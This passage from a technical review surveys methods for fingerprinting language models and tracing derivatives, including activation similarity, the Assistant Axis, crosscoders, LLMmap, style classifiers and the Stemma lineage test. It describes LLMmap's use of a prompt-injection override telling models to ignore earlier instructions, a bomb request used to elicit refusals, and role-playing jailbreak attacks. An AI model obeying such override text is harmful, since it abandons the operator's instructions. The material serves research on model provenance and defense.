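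A fault in how the software collected some models' activations seems more likely than shared inputs or wrong labels to explain why a derivative would resemble its source less than every unrelated model does. Shared inputs could raise the scores of unrelated models to those of the weaker derivatives, but they don't explain why a derivative would score lower than all of them. Wrong labels don't explain it because HuRef and PDF identified all of these derivatives correctly. The low score for quantization is also suspicious, since rounding usually changes activations only a little, and Zhang and colleagues included a 4-bit copy among the derivatives that scored above 0.95.

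Gemma-2-2B fits the shared-input explanation better. With the pretrained version as the source, the AUC was 0.942, but the average true positive rate at false positive rates up to 5% was only about 40%. A few unrelated models must therefore have outscored more than half of the derivatives.

REEF also has trouble distinguishing close relatives. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test on 34 public models in which the candidates included others from the suspect's own family. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of 22 suspects and in the top three for 21. REEF's ranking is therefore good evidence of a suspect's lineage but weaker evidence of which checkpoint it came from.

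### Do independently trained models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they are trained on different data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, models should become harder to identify from their activations with each generation, because unrelated models will have increasingly similar ones.

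Much of the evidence came from counting neighbours. For each input, an experimenter lists the $k$ other inputs whose representations are most similar to it in each model, then counts how many appear on both lists. Researchers also used CKA, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw CKA rises with the models' width (the number of activations per token), even when the models have nothing in common. If two models each produced 4,096 independent random numbers per input, their expected CKA on 200 inputs would be about 4,096/(4,096 + 200), or 0.95. Real activations vary in far fewer directions, which is why REEF's unrelated models scored nearer 0.2. Their scores also fell as Zhang and colleagues added inputs, as expected if the small sample caused part of the similarity.

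Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling one model's inputs, so that each row is paired with the wrong one, and recomputing the score many times. They take a threshold $\tau$ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time and rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

With a maximum of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour counts stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs.

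In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the second half of that conclusion. Gröger's team compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and corrected the highest score. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of directions in which the activations vary, so the correction can remove a real trend along with a false one. When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either halfway through the language model or at the end, CKA still trended in the same direction after correction. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

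REEF also uses a fixed layer, so the dispute about maxima doesn't affect it directly, but the effect of width does. More importantly, these studies compare language models with vision models, whereas an examiner usually compares two language models.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 14 language models, mostly from different families, on 800 reasoning problems and computed CKA for all 91 pairs. They split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. In a separate comparison, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained models scored 0.612.

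Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from the inputs, the common design or the effect of width. This supports the idea that unrelated models can look alike because they are given the same text, but mainly in the early layers. Later layers may therefore make better fingerprints. In REEF's experiments, derivatives of Llama-2-7B remained close to their source throughout their layers, with an average similarity of 0.993 between corresponding layers. A layer-by-layer test on LeaFBench's models would show whether that holds more widely.

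*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two models may agree on one set of inputs and differ on another, so any claim of similarity applies only to the inputs used. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about 0.8 between derivatives and unrelated models on TruthfulQA, but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. A threshold chosen on one set could therefore fail on the other.

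### Directions and levels

Researchers have found that some traits and concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Within a single model, these directions stay the same when the conversation changes, but the level of each trait can vary. A direction is a fixed list $v$ with one number per unit, and the trait's level at a given moment is the dot product of $v$ with the current activations $h$. For example, if $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (5, 5), the level is 7. If the next message changes the activations to (1, 2), the level falls to 2.2.

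The claim that a direction persists in the network is therefore much weaker than the claim that its level persists across contexts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested both claims on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, building on earlier work on "persona vectors", directions that correspond to character traits. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, while answering 240 questions, and averaged its activations for each role. They also recorded its activations when it answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for these ordinary answers minus the average for the roles.

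The main direction in which the roles differed was close to this axis in all three models. It arranged the roles almost identically, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. A direction this similar across models is of little use for telling them apart. Less prominent directions differed more between models. The second direction had a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

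The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma, which had not had that training, and found nearly identical main directions. When they added the axis from instruction-tuned models to the activations of base models, the base models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose.

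The level was much less stable. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed close to their usual level when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the level of the reply, so an examiner would learn more from a low level about the conversation than about which model was running.

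The level also affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ and, whenever the level fell below it, added just enough of the direction to restore it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

With a minimum of 5, the activations (1, 2) from the example would become (2.68, 4.24), which have a level of 5. Enforcing a minimum level at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four standard benchmarks.

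### Reusing a classifier on a derivative

If fine-tuning leaves a direction in place, a classifier that uses that direction in the original model should also work on the fine-tuned one. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish true from false answers using Llama-2-7B's activations. (Interpretability researchers often call these classifiers "probes", which are different from the probing questions described earlier.) Without retraining, the classifiers were about 80% accurate on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and about 50% accurate, or no better than chance, on unrelated models such as Mistral-7B.

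This means the classifier can itself serve as a lineage test, but it is fragile. It needs the units in their original order, so someone could defeat it by reordering them, and it cannot run on a model with a different number of units. CKA avoids both problems because it does not use individual units.

A direction that a classifier can read from a model's activations may also have little effect on what the model does. Usama and Chang trained classifiers to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The classifiers reached 66% accuracy, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the classifiers' directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers.

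### Model diffing

Model diffing compares the internals of a base model with those of its derivative to find out what training changed. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder learns a dictionary of "latents", each ideally corresponding to one concept. It then rebuilds both models' activations from the same few latents:

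$$\tilde h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}} + b^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\mathrm{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} + b^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

For an input $x$, latent $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ shared by both models, but a separate direction $d_j$ in each. The terms $b$ are constants. A latent whose direction in the base model has length zero contributes nothing there, and earlier researchers took such a latent to be a concept that chat training had introduced.

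Minder and colleagues showed that most of these apparent novelties came from the method. The original crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of every direction, which leads it to use few latents. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 on some input, and its true length is 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty of 2 per unit of length gives lengths of 3 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept then looks new in the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

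The crosscoder can also use one latent for a concept in the chat model and a different latent, or several, for the same concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which a supposedly new direction and a supposedly lost one had a cosine similarity of 1, so the dictionary contained the same direction twice.

To detect these errors, they measured how much each apparently new latent helped to explain the base model's activations. A latent for a truly new concept should barely help. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch and has no direct penalty on length. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

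These latents include ones for several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. To test how the latents affect the chat model's output, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 that looked most specific to the chat model, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the difference from the real chat model's next-token probabilities at the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half.

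The two models have much else in common. Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted how a model used its existing abilities and left the early layers largely unchanged. Their own experiments covered the middle layers of small models, and the dictionary missed part of the difference between the two models. Over whole responses, the activations it failed to rebuild contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as those it rebuilt.

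The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different inputs, because both models share a single activation strength for each latent. For example, a latent for refusing harmful requests could be a direction that chat training created, or one that the base model already had but did not activate when asked how to build a bomb.

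## Can a model be recognised from what it writes?

A passenger chatting with the rail company's assistant "Milo" can see only its answers, not its weights or activations. The obvious way to find out which model Milo runs on is to ask it.

### Asking for a name

Pasquini and colleagues asked the 42 models on which they tested LLMmap which model they were. Few gave their own name, and most of those gave only the family, such as Llama or Phi. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Others answered incorrectly. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, OpenChat 3.5 that it was ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B that it came from DeepMind.

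A model learns what to say about itself from text. Developers often fine-tune on answers from another company's model, and some of those answers mention that model's name. Fine-tuning can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B named Meta as its developer, but UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, named OpenAI. A model can also mistakenly refer users to another model's documentation, an error that *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes to training text that mentions popular services.

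The system prompt can also give a model a name, true or false. In a quick experiment, Variengien (2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they were. The models named the right family but not the right tier or version. In the companies' own chat products, the system prompt normally contains that information, so even a correct answer may come from the prompt and not from the weights.

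Models still often name the wrong developer when asked who made them. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract system prompts, reports that 11 of 41 models (27%) did so. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic. The counts add up to more than 11 because some models named different developers depending on how the researchers asked.

A model calling itself by another model's name is weak evidence that it was distilled from that model. In July 2026, SoylentNews carried a report on a study by Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim, who found that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, sometimes called themselves Claude. Berczi and Kim said that this did not prove distillation. A model could also pick up the name from Claude conversations that people had posted online. The name a model gives can also change, as Kimi K3 stopped calling itself Claude unprompted after July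 20.

A name in the system prompt can affect other answers too. GLM gave uncensored answers to 17% of politically sensitive questions about China by default, and to 85% when Berczi and Kim told it that it was Claude.

Asking a model about its identity can still help an examiner recognise it, even if the answer is false. Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4 while the larger Phi-3-medium calls itself Phi, so an examiner can use the wrong answer to tell them apart. Google's Gemma models decline to answer, in wording that Pasquini and colleagues saw in no other model. The researchers got the most consistent results from "Who created you?", where the answers depended less on the system prompt than answers to "What's your name?" did, probably because companies often rename an assistant but seldom tell it who made it.

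### LLMmap: eight questions

LLMmap combines identity questions with several other kinds. Pasquini and colleagues chose its eight questions from about 50 candidates by greedy search, which adds whichever question raises accuracy most, given those already chosen. If the first question separates every pair of models except two, the best second question is one that separates those two pairs, even if it separates few others.

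| Question | What it draws out |
|---|---|
| Who created you? (with an override) | Claimed origin |
| Tell me how to build a bomb. | Wording of a refusal |
| What is the size of your training dataset? | Claims about training, often invented |
| Is climate change a pressing global issue, true or false? | Training on contested subjects |
| What's your data cutoff date? | Claims about training |
| What LLM are you exactly? (with an override) | Claimed identity |
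| A greeting in French, English and Spanish | Choice of language |
| Is 9/11 real? (with an override) | Training on contested subjects |

The override is a string of brackets and symbols followed by an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions. Attackers use this trick, called prompt injection, to make a model disregard its system prompt. Adding the override to "Who created you?" raised accuracy by 4%. The bomb question needs no override because most models refuse it whatever the system prompt, each in its own wording.

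To prepare for unknown deployments, Pasquini and colleagues simulated many of them. Each configuration combined three choices:

- a temperature between 0 and 1 and a setting that discourages repeated words;
- one of 60 system prompts, for example for a banking assistant or a library guide;
- in a fifth of cases, either retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step.

They used half of the system prompts and other components for training and the other half for testing, so the classifier was tested on system prompts that were not in its training data. For training, they collected answers from each model under 75 configurations.

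The classifier works in four steps:

1. An existing embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A small network layer joins the two lists and compresses them to 384 numbers.
3. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, combines the eight results into one list.
4. A final layer turns that list into a score for each of the 42 models, and the highest score wins.

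In 2024 this classifier identified the right model 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only the first three questions. The newest models on the list were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. LLMmap mostly confused it with close relatives such as Smaug, Abacus.AI's fine-tuned version of it.

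The open-set version leaves out the final layer and uses the combined list of numbers as the model's signature. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on pairs of answer sets to produce similar signatures when both sets came from the same model under different configurations, and different signatures when they came from different models. An examiner can add a new model by storing its signature, without retraining the network, and identify a suspect model by finding the stored signature with the highest cosine similarity to its own.

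This version was right 91% of the time for models used in training. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training and only stored its signature, accuracy fell to 81.2%. Accuracy was almost the same for ten newer models, and most of the wrong answers were relatives of the right model.

An examiner also needs to recognise when no stored signature fits. Pasquini and colleagues trained a second classifier to do this, using six statistics, including the mean, minimum and variance of the distances to all stored signatures. A single cut-off on the distance to the nearest signature didn't work because the normal distance varied from model to model. The classifier was right in 82.3% of test cases, where guessing would have scored 50%, but its error rate is still high for a method that might be used to support an accusation.

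Pasquini and colleagues simulated a company trying to hide its model by replacing any answer that contained a developer's name or a typical refusal phrase. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but other kinds of question restored most of it. Even with 30 ordinary requests picked at random, such as one for a film recommendation, LLMmap reached about 90% accuracy after it was retrained. A company could hardly block such requests without making its product useless.

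### Recognising a model by its style

An examiner may not need probes if ordinary requests are enough to identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could recognise a model from a single answer to an everyday prompt. They gave the same prompts to five chat services (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They then fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 answers from each service and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

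A classifier identified which service had written a text 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.3% for four smaller instruction-tuned models and 87.3% for their pretrained versions, against 25% for guessing. Classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models' answers to one collection of prompts were also 88% to 99% accurate on answers to three other collections with different kinds of prompt.

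Sun and colleagues tested which parts of a text identify the model that wrote it by removing different parts and training a new classifier on what was left.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat services (guessing: 20%) | Four pretrained models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
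| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Word choice is the strongest single signal. Shuffling the words of unpunctuated text destroys the grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary, and it lowered accuracy by only six points. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the others.

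Formatting is a weaker clue to which model wrote a text, but it still helps distinguish models. Sun and colleagues isolated it by keeping the headings, lists, bold type and similar elements and replacing all other text with a placeholder. GPT-4o often put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude used plain lists. Pretrained models mostly write plain text, so formatting does little to identify them.

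The role of meaning is harder to measure. Sun and colleagues used another language model to rewrite the texts, which should have removed most of the original word choices, and concluded that meaning matters more than the exact words. But their translation prompt didn't include instructions about formatting. If the translations kept the headings and lists, those alone could account for much of the 91.8%. The 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries is better evidence that the models' responses differ in content, because summarising removes the layout along with much of the detail.

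Each row of the table has its own classifier, so the table shows that identifying information remains after rewriting, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary answers would recognise the model from a rewritten answer. An examiner who doesn't know that a company paraphrases its model's answers would probably do worse than these classifiers.

Style barely depends on the sampling settings. When Sun and colleagues tried to tell which of five temperatures had produced an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, they were right only 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Formatting instructions also had little effect. Accuracy in telling the four instruction-tuned models apart was still 93.0% when every prompt asked for a single short paragraph, and 91.4% when every prompt asked for plain text. Sun and colleagues did not test a system prompt that gives an assistant a new character, which is a much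 stronger instruction.

The high accuracy also depends on the list of candidates. Four sizes of Qwen2.5 were much harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier with Microsoft's Phi-4 in place of Grok. When they gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

### Style follows the training text

An owner can use writing style to find copies of a model only if models derived from it keep that style. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning can overwrite it. They took the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which share no ancestry, and fine-tuned both on the same conversations generated by ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling their writing apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

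In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, even though they started from the same model.

The fine-tuning text therefore determined style far more than the starting weights did. The developer's own instruction tuning also changes a model's style. A classifier could distinguish the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, about as easily as it could distinguish the instruction-tuned models of two different companies.

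### Black-box results on LeaFBench

LeaFBench tests whether an examiner can recognise a model's derivatives from their answers. Shao and colleagues ran LLMmap, TRAP and Model Equality Testing (MET) on the same 1,937 pairs of source and suspect models that they used for the white-box methods. MET compares two samples of responses.

In TRAP, the owner of the source model first chooses an answer, such as the number 729. The owner writes a base prompt, adds a meaningless string to the end, and uses the source model's gradients to adjust the string until the model gives that answer. The owner then sends the finished prompt to the suspect model. An unrelated model should be unlikely to answer 729, so a match suggests that the suspect comes from the source. The owner needs white-box access to the source but not to the suspect.

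TRAP's search is slow. In a speed test on four Qwen models, it took about three hours, while LLMmap and MET each took just over a minute. Shao and colleagues limited the search to 100 steps, which they considered sufficient.

LLMmap reached an AUC of 0.632, MET 0.654 and TRAP 0.712. A fourth method, which averages the embeddings of a model's answers without a classifier trained to tell models apart, reached 0.581. At a 1% false positive rate, LLMmap found 25.3% of the derivatives.

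The accuracy figures look better but are less informative because, going by the benchmark's composition, only about 14% of the pairs are true matches. A program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 84% for LLMmap and 82% for TRAP.

### Why the scores are so much lower

LLMmap's 95.3% and its AUC of 0.632 come from different tasks. The 95.3% is from Pasquini and colleagues' test, where the classifier already had answers from every candidate model and only had to pick the closest match. The AUC is from LeaFBench, where LLMmap had to judge whether a suspect model descends from a source model, and the suspect could be a derivative it had no answers from.

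LLMmap's training even works against this task. Six of its 42 models, including Smaug, are derivatives of others on the list. The training rewarded the network for giving Smaug and its parent different signatures, whereas LeaFBench treats a failure to link them as an error.

The choice of sources also lowers the scores. Six of LeaFBench's 13 sources are pretrained models, which tend to continue a text instead of answering a question, while most of the suspects are instruction-tuned. Averaging Shao and colleagues' figures by type of source shows the size of this effect.

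| Method | Pretrained source | Instruction-tuned source |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| MET | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| TRAP | 0.59 | 0.84 |

When the source is a pretrained model, the AUCs are close to chance. Shao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models' answers are too varied to give a clear signal. Another possible explanation, based on Sun and colleagues' results, is that a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version write too differently for a comparison of style to match them. Leaving out the pretrained sources closes 30% to 45% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the method.

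The rest of the gap depends on what was done to the suspect model. Each cell in the next table gives the AUC over all 13 sources, then the average share of true pairs found at false positive rates up to 5%. The shares come from undoing the usual rescaling of the partial AUC, and random scores would give 2.5%.

| Suspect | LLMmap | MET | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, unmodified | 0.682 (54%) | 0.725 (54%) | 0.757 (42%) |
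| General system prompt | 0.650 (33%) | 0.659 (43%) | 0.728 (36%) |
| Role-playing prompt | 0.677 (49%) | 0.719 (54%) | 0.762 (41%) |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.680 (46%) | 0.721 (54%) | 0.750 (41%) |
| Different sampling settings | 0.679 (46%) | 0.728 (48%) | 0.757 (42%) |
| Retrieved documents | 0.696 (26%) | 0.699 (41%) | 0.697 (21%) |
| Quantization | 0.551 (12%) | 0.589 (18%) | 0.743 (12%) |
| Fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.566 (9%) | 0.509 (6%) | 0.661 (10%) |
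| Other fine-tuning | 0.535 (6%) | 0.505 (10%) | 0.619 (7%) |
| Merging | 0.579 (14%) | 0.568 (18%) | 0.670 (16%) |
| Distillation | 0.515 (2%) | 0.561 (11%) | 0.567 (9%) |

Even unmodified suspects have a low AUC, but this reflects the choice of sources rather than fragility. The seven instruction-tuned models form 13 true pairs, seven that compare a model with itself and six that compare a model with its pretrained version. LLMmap and MET both find 54% of these pairs, or 7/13, so they probably recognised every model when the source was the same model and failed whenever it was the pretrained version.

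System prompts and sampling settings lowered the AUC by at most 0.07, although general system prompts cut LLMmap's share from 54% to 33%. Retrieved documents did more harm at low false positive rates, where they halved the share for LLMmap and TRAP. This loss would matter to an examiner who has to avoid false accusations, but LLMmap's AUC rose slightly despite it.

Changes to the weights impaired the methods far more. After ordinary fine-tuning, none of the three found more than 10% of the true pairs. The low rate again partly reflects a difference of task, because people fine-tune a model to change what it writes, and a test for exact versions should detect that change. But for an owner tracing copies, missing these pairs is a failure. Stemma, a newer test designed for derivatives, does considerably better.

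The quantization figures are harder to accept. MET found only 18% of true pairs when the suspect was quantized, compared with 54% when it was role-playing. One of the role-playing prompts told the model to be Elon Musk, which ought to change its answers much more than rounding its weights does. The software may have run the quantized copies differently from the other models, or the role-playing prompts may have had less effect than intended. REEF also did unexpectedly badly on quantized models in this benchmark. Rerunning the seven instruction-tuned models and their quantized copies with identical prompts and settings would show how much of the loss is real.

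## Which behaviours do derivatives inherit?

The legal software firm fine-tuned Tern-9B on contracts to change what it writes, so a test of writing style may fail to identify Tern-9B as the source of "Clause". Tern's developer would do better to look for behaviour that training on contracts does not change, such as the mistakes the model makes about geology or astronomy.

### Why errors are better evidence than correct answers

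If two models both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, they have probably just learned the same fact. If both say Sydney, that is also weak evidence of a common origin, because the mistake is common. If both say Darwin, a common origin is more plausible, because that mistake is rarer.

Shared unusual errors are stronger evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers are. Suppose, for illustration, that a derivative keeps 90% of its source's answers, right or wrong, while an unrelated model matches 85% of the source's correct answers but only 5% of its unusual wrong ones. A shared correct answer is then 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, times as likely if the models are related, and a shared unusual error is 0.90/0.05, or 18, times as likely. If the questions are independent, ten shared correct answers are together less than twice as likely if the models are related, while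 two shared unusual errors are 324 times as likely.

Scholars use the same principle when they build stemmata, the family trees that show how a text passed from one manuscript to another. They give little weight to a variant that several scribes could easily have introduced independently, and more weight to a distinctive one.

### Decision regions

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, built a black-box lineage test on this principle (this is a different Zhang from the lead author of *REEF*). They use multiple-choice questions, which reduce every answer to one of a few options, however the model words it. Each model $M$ then divides the questions into regions according to the option it chooses:

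$$R_d^M = \{q : h_M(q) = d\}$$

$h_M(q)$ is the option that model $M$ chooses on question $q$, and the decision region $R_d^M$ is the set of questions on which $M$ chooses option $d$. A derivative inherits its source's decision regions to the extent that it chooses the same options as the source on the same questions.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by comparing Qwen2.5-7B with its own instruction-tuned version and with Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the same company but a different lineage. On 40 random questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, the instruction-tuned version chose the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 questions that Stemma selected, the counts were 39 and 10. Random guessing among four options would give 10 matches on average.

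The selection helped mainly by finding questions on which the unrelated model differed. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities for all four options, on a scale where 1 means identical. The relative's similarity rose only from 0.75 to 0.80, while the unrelated model's fell from 0.56 to 0.33.

### Choosing the questions

Stemma starts with 3,000 MMLU questions and presents each one four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. This matters because models sometimes favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. A question has to meet three criteria:

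- **Stability:** the source must choose the same option, by content, in more than half of the rotations.
- **Robustness:** the source must prefer that option clearly. The measure is the logarithm of the option's probability minus that of its strongest rival, averaged over the rotations, and it must not be negative. Probabilities of 60% and 15% give a margin of 1.39, while 35% and 30% give only 0.15, which a little fine-tuning could reverse.
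- **Specificity:** the source's choice must be wrong, and an unrelated "background" model must make the same choice in fewer than half of the rotations.

Five invented questions show how the criteria work together.

| Source's usual choice | Rotations in which the source chose it | Average margin | Rotations in which the background model chose it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 4 | 2.1 | 4 | Rejected, not an error |
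| Wrong option | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | Rejected, unstable |
| Wrong option | 3 | −0.2 | 0 | Rejected, not robust |
| Wrong option | 4 | 1.4 | 3 | Rejected, common error |
| Wrong option | 4 | 1.4 | 0 | Kept |

Stemma then ranks the remaining questions, favouring large margins and penalising errors that the background model shares, and keeps the best 40. The examiner puts these to the suspect in all four rotations and computes the alignment score:

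$$A(S,T) = \frac{1}{KC}\sum_{q}\sum_{\pi} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat d_T(q,\pi) = h_S(q)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the source, $T$ is the suspect, $K$ is the number of questions, $C$ is the number of rotations, and $\hat d_T(q,\pi)$ is the option the suspect chooses on question $q$ in rotation $\pi$. With 40 questions and four rotations, the suspect gives 160 answers, and it scores 0.95 if 152 of them match the source's. An answer that names no option counts as a mismatch. To keep such answers rare, the examiner first tries six prompt formats on 100 other questions and picks one that the suspect answers reliably.

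### Results across weights and deployments

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public checkpoints from seven lineages. Each lineage has a pretrained model, its instruction-tuned version and six other derivatives, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized models. Using two sources per lineage gives 770 pairs, of which 98 are related. Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

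Repeating the test with less careful selection shows how much the errors contribute.

| Questions used | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 random questions | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| 40 random questions that the source gets wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| 40 random questions that meet all the criteria | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The 40 highest-ranked questions | 0.967 | 87.8% |

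Leaving out the questions that the source answers correctly was enough to triple the number of relatives found. The subject of the questions also matters. Stemma found 71% of related pairs with one collection of questions about everyday situations and 58% with another, perhaps because such questions have less clear-cut answers.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the weights of the seven instruction-tuned models unchanged and varied their deployment. The 11 alternative configurations included system prompts, role-playing as Stephen Hawking, step-by-step reasoning, retrieved documents and different sampling settings. On 1,260 pairs, Stemma's AUC was 0.995, and it found 93.5% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. The rail company's system prompt would therefore probably not hide Milo's origin.

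These figures are much better than those of the black-box methods on LeaFBench. The difference doesn't seem to come from easier test models, because LLMmap scored about the same on Stemma's 770 pairs (0.665) as on LeaFBench. The evidence on false matches is again limited, since all 672 unrelated pairs come from seven lineages, although three of those are Qwen lineages with similar designs and training.

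To choose the questions for Stemma, the examiner needs the source's next-token scores, which an owner has but an outsider may not. The examiner needs only text from the suspect. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the provider doesn't try to evade the test. A provider may know how Stemma works but not which questions the examiner has chosen. But MMLU is public, so a provider who expected the test could train a copy on the whole collection and remove many of the inherited errors. Private questions would make this harder.

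### Next-token agreement

An examiner can also compare models by their next-token predictions, without looking for errors. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same random fragments of text and count how often their predictions match. They avoid fragments such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way.

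The share of matching tokens means little without a baseline, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its source. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the candidate source significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 55% of 1,000 fragments and with the closest control on 48%. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 1,100 tests. With only 100 fragments, it would arise about once in six tests. Each extra control makes a chance result more likely, so the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are more comparisons. With ten controls and an overall 5% risk, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

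Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the matches they reported were correct.

However, the calculation controls only for chance. It shows that the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles the controls, which can also happen when the two models were trained on similar data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Pythia, a family of research models. Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained separately on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for the second. The two agreed on 79.8% of next tokens, while Pythia-1.4b and one of its own fine-tuned versions agreed on 77.1%. None of the ten controls exceeded 64.5%, so the test would have declared the two independent models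 related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000.

Prompt format also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, next-token agreement had an AUC of 0.556. When they sent plain text to every model, the AUC rose to 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still found more of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate (89.8% against 81.6%).

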